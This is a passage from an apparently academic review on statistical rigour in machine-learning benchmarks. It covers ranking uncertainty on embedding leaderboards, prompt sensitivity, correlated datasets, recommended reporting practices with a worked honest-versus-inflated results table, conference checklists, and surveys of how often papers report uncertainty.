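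In Oh's sensitivity checks, lowering the required win rate from 60% to 50% changes nothing on the two leaderboards with eight datasets, because eight is too few for a model's win rate to fall between those thresholds. Four wins give a rate of exactly 50%, which fails under both rules, and five give 62.5%, which passes under both.

### Ninety-three models on 22 tasks

*MTEB-BR* (Stekel, 2026) compares 93 text embedding models on 22 tasks in Brazilian Portuguese, excluding translated datasets. Stekel used the bootstrap to redraw the list of tasks 10,000 times and counted two models as separated if one had the higher mean on more than 95% of the lists. This rule separated 78.7% of the 4,278 pairs of models, but only about 3% of the pairs adjacent in the ranking.

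The leader, gemini-embedding-001, averages 68.2 points out of 100, with a 95% interval from 60.6 to 75.3. That interval includes the mean scores of all the other models in the top 15. But the leader's rank almost always stays between first and fifth, because a list of tasks with many hard ones lowers every model's score. A comparison of two models should therefore use their score differences on the same lists rather than their separate intervals. By this comparison, the leader beats 87 of the other 92 models.

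Ranks further down are less certain. The interval for the sixth-placed model runs from 1st to 23rd, and for the 15th-placed model from 6th to 33rd. Stekel treats the top six, whose means are within two points of each other, as a group that the benchmark can't put in order.

Both headline percentages depend on which models Stekel included. The 93 models span 43 points, so neighbours are less than half a point apart on average, and it is unsurprising that few of them separate. Adding weak models would raise the share of all pairs that separate but wouldn't help anyone choose among the best. Stekel also dropped candidate tasks that distinguished models poorly, which should raise the 78.7%, although the last round of cuts barely changed the ranking.

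Two models in the top six typically differ by about half a point, but the difference varies by about five points from task to task. Stekel estimates that separating neighbours at the top would take hundreds of tasks. This is consistent with a rough calculation that, with 270 tasks, a true lead of half a point would have only an even chance of meeting the 95% rule. A user choosing among these six models would do better to compare their prices and licences.

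### The wording of the prompt

Redrawing the datasets leaves the experiment's other choices unchanged, including the prompt, a short instruction that many embedding models accept along with the text. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested six models on 11 embedding tasks, using about 40 suitable prompts per task written by language models. For a typical model and task, the standard deviation of the scores across prompts was 2% to 6% of their mean, but for some combinations it reached 30% to 45%.

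Kostiuk and Enevoldsen then ranked the models by Borda count. When one model used its best prompt for each task and the others used their worst, any of the six could come first, including the one that normally came last. This is an upper limit, since it requires one person to choose the prompts for every model. More realistically, a developer would optimize only their own model's prompts, which the MTEB software allows. When bge-large used its best prompts and the other models used their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third.

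The tests were in English and the six models are fairly small, so larger models may be less sensitive. Some of the improvement is luck, because the highest of 40 noisy scores tends to overstate how good a prompt is.

### Whether more datasets help

Oh argues that adding datasets doesn't fix fragility. The fragility rate was 30% with random selections of seven HELM MMLU subjects and 39% with all 57. But Oh's tests are easier to pass by luck on a small benchmark. If two models are equally good and their differences follow a bell curve, the winner has about a 60% chance of passing the effect-size test with seven datasets, but only about 14% with 57. The rate may be higher on the full benchmark partly because the tests detect weak leads there that they would miss with seven subjects.

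Different subsets of tasks produce similar rankings when the tasks are near-copies of each other. They produce different rankings when different models do well on different tasks, or when there are too few tasks to average out chance. Oh also writes that every subset would produce the same ranking if tasks gave independent evidence, but the opposite is closer to the truth.

Similar datasets cause a different problem, which is that they make results look more certain than they are. The 72 forecasting datasets in Oh's analysis are really 18 datasets, each with four forecast lengths. If the four versions gave identical differences, a p-value of 0.20 from 18 datasets would shrink to about 0.01, although the researcher would have learned nothing new. More generally, if datasets come in groups of *m* and the differences within a group have correlation ρ, then *N* datasets are worth about

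*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 72 would be worth about 29.

Shchur and colleagues avoid using one dataset with several forecast lengths because this creates correlated tasks. But 61 of their 100 tasks use data that also appears at another sampling frequency. For example, one set of electricity transformer measurements appears at 15-minute, hourly, daily and weekly frequencies. Their bootstrap treats these tasks as independent, so its confidence intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. Resampling whole data sources instead of single tasks would fix this. The ranking seems more robust, since it stays nearly the same when every field of application gets equal weight.

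Stekel's 22 tasks come from 17 collections of text. The model rankings on two tasks based on the same collection of search queries have a correlation of 0.97, compared with an average of 0.53 across all pairs of tasks. Removing four overlapping tasks hardly changes the overall ranking, but only seven of the top ten models stay the same.

Adding datasets of the same kinds makes a ranking more precise for those kinds of data, but it can't show how a method would do on others. Stekel compared the Portuguese ranking with MTEB's multilingual leaderboard and found a correlation of 0.75 across the 55 models that appear on both. But Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B ranked third on the multilingual leaderboard and 49th on the Portuguese one, with its largest deficit in retrieval. Stekel suggests that the multilingual leaderboard relies heavily on English and translated text. If so, resampling its tasks would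 not have revealed the model's weakness in Portuguese.

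## Reporting conventions that address these problems

Many distortions in published tables persist because readers can't see what the authors did. Blank cells and copied scores do little harm if the authors explain why a cell is blank or where a score came from. The procedure below makes such choices visible, and most of it requires no new experiments.

### The procedure

1. Before running anything, write down the datasets, the methods, the comparisons that matter, the tests and the rule for failed runs. Authors who decide these things after seeing the scores may pick the version that suits their method, even without meaning to. A comparison planned in advance also needs a milder correction for multiple testing, or none. If the plan changes, report the change and the reason.

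2. Publish every method's score on every dataset, in a file that readers can load, so that they can calculate whichever mean, rank or test they prefer. Do this when the paper appears. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023), in *REFORMS*, cite a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had promised to share data on request, of which 1,669 did not. It is better still to release each model's predictions, as Erickson and colleagues do for TabArena. Of the 13 earlier tabular benchmarks they reviewed, two did this and four shared no reusable results at all. Predictions show how often two methods are right on the same cases, which Christodoulou and colleagues mostly had to assume.

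3. Say how many runs each score summarizes, and whether it is their average or the best of them. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, calculate that if scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs will be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the best of ten 1.54. With a standard deviation of two points, reporting the best of ten test scores would add about three points, enough to reverse most of the gaps in the invented table. Describe the tuning too. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) includes applying the same tuning procedure to the baselines in its minimum standard.

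4. Mark each missing entry with its cause, and give the hardware, the memory and the time limit. A reader with a larger machine needs to know whether the method would run there. Yue and colleagues gave such details for StemGNN's memory failures but had none for DTW's missing score on InsectWingbeat.

5. State how many datasets enter each average. Without this, readers can't tell that two means in the same row cover different datasets, or that the authors counted empty cells as zero.

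6. Mark every copied score with its source and the version of the dataset. Otherwise errors can spread unnoticed, like the 0.133 on ERing. Erickson and colleagues found that tabular benchmarks often used the same name for datasets with different features or even different targets. Rerunning a method can go wrong as well. When Chung and colleagues replaced self-reported MTEB scores with a central collection of results, the BGE models at first did much worse than their developers had reported, because the software did not add the prefixes that these models expect before each text. The MTEB results now record the versions of the task, data, model and code.

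7. Give the results on the common datasets and also under one stated rule for failures. The first shows how accurate the methods are where they all run, and the second what a failure costs a user.

8. For each pair that matters, show the mean difference, the win/tie/loss count and an interval. The mean and the win count can favour different methods, as they do for A and B. The interval shows how uncertain the mean difference is.

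9. State the bolding rule. Readers otherwise have to guess whether a bold figure marks a significant result or just the highest number in the row.

### One set of scores, two papers

Suppose researchers are introducing method B and writing up the seven-dataset example, in which B runs out of memory on D7. They used a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and decided in advance to replace failed runs with a constant predictor, which scores 35 on D7. They could report the results honestly with this table and a note that bold marks the highest score on each dataset and doesn't imply a significant difference.

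| Accuracy (%) | A | B (new) | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 90 | **91** | 88 |
| D2 | 80 | **81** | 78 |
| D3 | 70 | **71** | 68 |
| D4 | 85 | **86** | 83 |
| D5 | **60** | 50 | 58 |
| D6 | **75** | 73 | 74 |
| D7 | **40** | out of memory (24 GB) | 39 |
| Mean, six common datasets | 76.7 | 75.3 | 74.8 |
| Mean, all seven, with a constant predictor for B on D7 | 71.4 | 69.6 | 69.7 |

The text could read:

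> B ran out of memory on D7, even with a batch size of one. On the six datasets that both methods completed, B beats A by one point on each of four and loses on the other two. Its mean is 1.3 points lower than A's (95% t-interval: 6.0 lower to 3.3 higher) because it trails by ten points on D5. These results do not establish which method is more accurate on other datasets.

The same scores also support a much more impressive paper:

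| Method | Mean accuracy | Average rank | Datasets won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71.4 | 1.57 | 3 |
| B (new) | **75.3** | **1.33** | **4** |

> B sets a new state of the art. It outperforms A by 3.9 points on average, has a better average rank and comes first on most datasets.

The figures in the second version are calculated correctly, but B's mean and average rank omit D7, while A's include it. Leaving out C also helps B, whose average rank would otherwise be 1.67, behind A's 1.57. Comparing only A and B is defensible unless the authors dropped C after seeing how it affected the ranks.

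A careful reader could tell that an average rank of 1.33 doesn't cover seven datasets, but couldn't find out which dataset is missing or why.

### What conferences require

The best-known rules are those of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In its template for authors, NeurIPS (2026) asks 16 questions, which authors must answer with yes, no or not applicable and a sentence or two of justification. It rejects papers without these answers before review.

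The seventh question is whether the paper reports error bars "suitably and correctly defined" or other information about statistical significance. To answer yes, authors need to report error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for at least the experiments that support their main claims. They should say what source of variation the error bars capture, how they calculated them, what they assumed, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error.

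Those instructions would clear up most ambiguous "±" signs. However, NeurIPS's examples of sources of variation are the data split, the initial state, a randomly drawn parameter and the overall run, not the choice of datasets. Authors can therefore truthfully answer yes based on three random seeds while ranking methods on a handful of datasets.

The eighth question is about computing resources. Authors should give the type of processor, the memory and the running time, and disclose whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, for example because some runs failed. This covers part of the fourth step above, but authors are not asked to explain why a particular cell is empty or to state how many datasets an average includes.

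Two papers answer the NeurIPS form's question on significance differently. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for tables that contain text, answers yes. It lists 95% intervals for its average scores and states that its critical difference diagrams use a Friedman test followed by a Conover-Iman test, at the 0.05 level. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which trains AI agents to do machine learning research, answers no because it has no hypothesis tests, but it reports the outcome of every task. NeurIPS accepts a no with a good reason, such as the cost of repeated runs. Full outcomes may be more useful to a reader checking a comparison than a yes supported by a single error bar.

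*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) notes that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) introduced an optional reproducibility statement instead of a compulsory checklist. McGill University's earlier *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* is more specific than the NeurIPS checklist about the third step, with a box for the exact number of training and evaluation runs.

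Kapoor and colleagues' REFORMS checklist has 32 items, which 19 researchers agreed on. It is for studies that use machine learning as evidence for a scientific claim. Kapoor and colleagues consider a typical NeurIPS paper outside its scope, although they think parts of it could help there. Under the first item, researchers state the population their claim is about. For a score table, they would name the kinds of dataset on which they expect their ranking to hold. Other items cover excluded samples and the reasons for excluding them, the computing infrastructure, and the assumptions behind each statistical test. If "samples" included whole datasets, the item on exclusions would cover many of the omissions described earlier.

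### Whether checklists help

In *standard error of what now* (2025), the machine learning researcher Ben Recht says he thinks the statistical rules have gone too far. Recht traces how NeurIPS expanded one line about error bars in 2021 into a long paragraph by 2024, and complains that nobody has shown that the rules improve papers. For a test with 15 questions, Recht recommends just looking at the answers. Recht also finds it absurd that authors must explain their normal approximations but need not release their code.

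Looking at a model's answers is a good way to learn what it can do, but it doesn't show whether a one-case lead on AtrialFibrillation is meaningful. Recht is more convincing about which reporting norms to prioritize. In *metascience of pull requests* (2025), Recht agrees with the statistician Andrew Gelman that preregistration (publishing a study's plan in advance) is valuable but should not be compulsory. Recht would strengthen only the norm of openness about code, data and models. Openness about scores would help readers of a large table more than any single compulsory test, because they could then run the tests themselves.

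Some evidence suggests that checklists change what authors report. Kapoor and colleagues cite a finding that about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce their results. After the conference introduced a checklist in 2019, the share rose to over 75%, although including these materials was optional. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) analysed 10,405 checklist responses from language-processing conferences and found that authors reported summary statistics and tuning details more often after the checklist was introduced. Neither comparison had a control group, so other changes in the field may explain part of the increases.

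Researchers can also tick a checklist item without doing the work it describes. *Reproducibility in NLP* found that submissions with more yes answers had higher acceptance rates, except for those with a yes for every item, and suggests that some of those answers were untrue. Published code is also hard to count. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) found public code for around half of the 2024 papers at three leading conferences, while another count put the figure at 20%. Many of the papers supplied training code without the trained model.

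### Software

The Python library scikit-posthocs draws critical difference diagrams, and Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues provide free Python code for the multi-comparison matrix. This code takes a table with one row per method and one column per dataset. A paper that compares one new method with 23 others can print only the 23 matrix cells that involve the new method, instead of the cells for all 276 pairs of methods.

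Users can change the significance level for bold type in the matrix, so authors should state it in the caption. The input holds only scores and has no place to record why an entry is missing, so authors still have to choose a rule for failures and report it.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

A paper can follow all nine steps and still exaggerate in its abstract. Oh reports that the share of abstracts mentioning "state-of-the-art" frequently exceeds 30% at major conferences. Some of those abstracts may only use the term for competing methods, so the share that call their own method state-of-the-art is probably lower.

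Oh recommends wording that fits the results, such as "ranks first on this benchmark" or "achieves lowest average error". Readers may still take these phrases to mean general superiority, so Oh also recommends printing win rates and effect sizes beside them. In the example with B's memory failure, a paper could not call either A or B better overall. A has the higher mean on the six common datasets, and its effect size of 0.30 passes Oh's test, but A wins on only two of the six, and removing D5 puts B ahead.

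One objection is that engineers only want to know which model is best on average. Oh replies that authors should then claim only that a model is best on average.

A more serious objection is that authors who hedge will lose out to those who don't. Oh accepts this, and also that reviewers routinely ask for comparisons with the state of the art however modestly authors describe their results, so it is rational for authors to claim first place. Oh concludes that conferences must change the rules for everyone at once, as medicine did with CONSORT, a checklist for reporting clinical trials, and GRADE, a system that rates the quality of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. Under the new rules, reviewers would check whether the wording fits the statistics and stop routinely asking for more baselines.

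NeurIPS already has rules that encourage such conventions. The first question on its checklist is whether the main claims reflect the paper's contributions and scope, and its guidance says that claims should match the results and how far they are likely to generalize. NeurIPS also promises authors that it will instruct reviewers not to penalize honesty about limitations. NeurIPS (2026) says in its reviewer guidelines that evaluating existing methods can be as valuable as inventing one, and it has a category for negative results, though with a high bar for significance and originality. The same guidelines still list doing a difficult task "in a better way than previous work" among the signs of significance.

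Exaggerated claims persist despite the general principle against them. Reviewers can easily disagree about whether "outperforms" is too strong. A required line giving the number of datasets won, tied, lost and missing against the strongest rival would be easier to check. It would also protect cautious authors better, because their competitors would have to report it too.

### How many papers report uncertainty

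Bajgar and colleagues searched the 194 papers from ICLR 2017 for nine hypothesis-testing terms, including "p-value", "t-test" and "Wilcoxon". Only 11 papers contained any of them, and 11 contained "confidence interval", although 174 had a heading with the word "experiment". The count is rough, since a paper can mention a p-value without calculating one, or use a bootstrap without mentioning any of the nine terms.

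Later surveys cover other kinds of paper and give very different figures. *Pushing the Boundary* (2024) looked at 85 studies that use deep learning to predict how a program's settings affect its performance. Of these, 79 used no statistical test, and 95% did not measure an effect size. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, found that statistical testing was rare. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the review found that 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

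In medical imaging, *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou et al., 2024) examined all 221 segmentation papers from MICCAI 2023. More than half did not assess variability in performance, and only one reported confidence intervals. Papers that did report uncertainty mostly used the standard deviation, which describes how much results vary from case to case or run to run but doesn't directly show how precise the estimated average is.

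*Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2026) reports the highest figure, with statistical tests in 48.8% of the papers in one conference track and corrections for multiple tests in 13.7%. If both percentages refer to all the papers, about 28% of those with a test made a correction. Some of the others may not have needed one because they compared only two methods.

These surveys differ too much in field and definition to show whether practice has improved since 2017. They also count any test or error bar, no matter how it was used. A paper with a standard deviation over three seeds could count as reporting uncertainty even if its averages covered different datasets for different methods.
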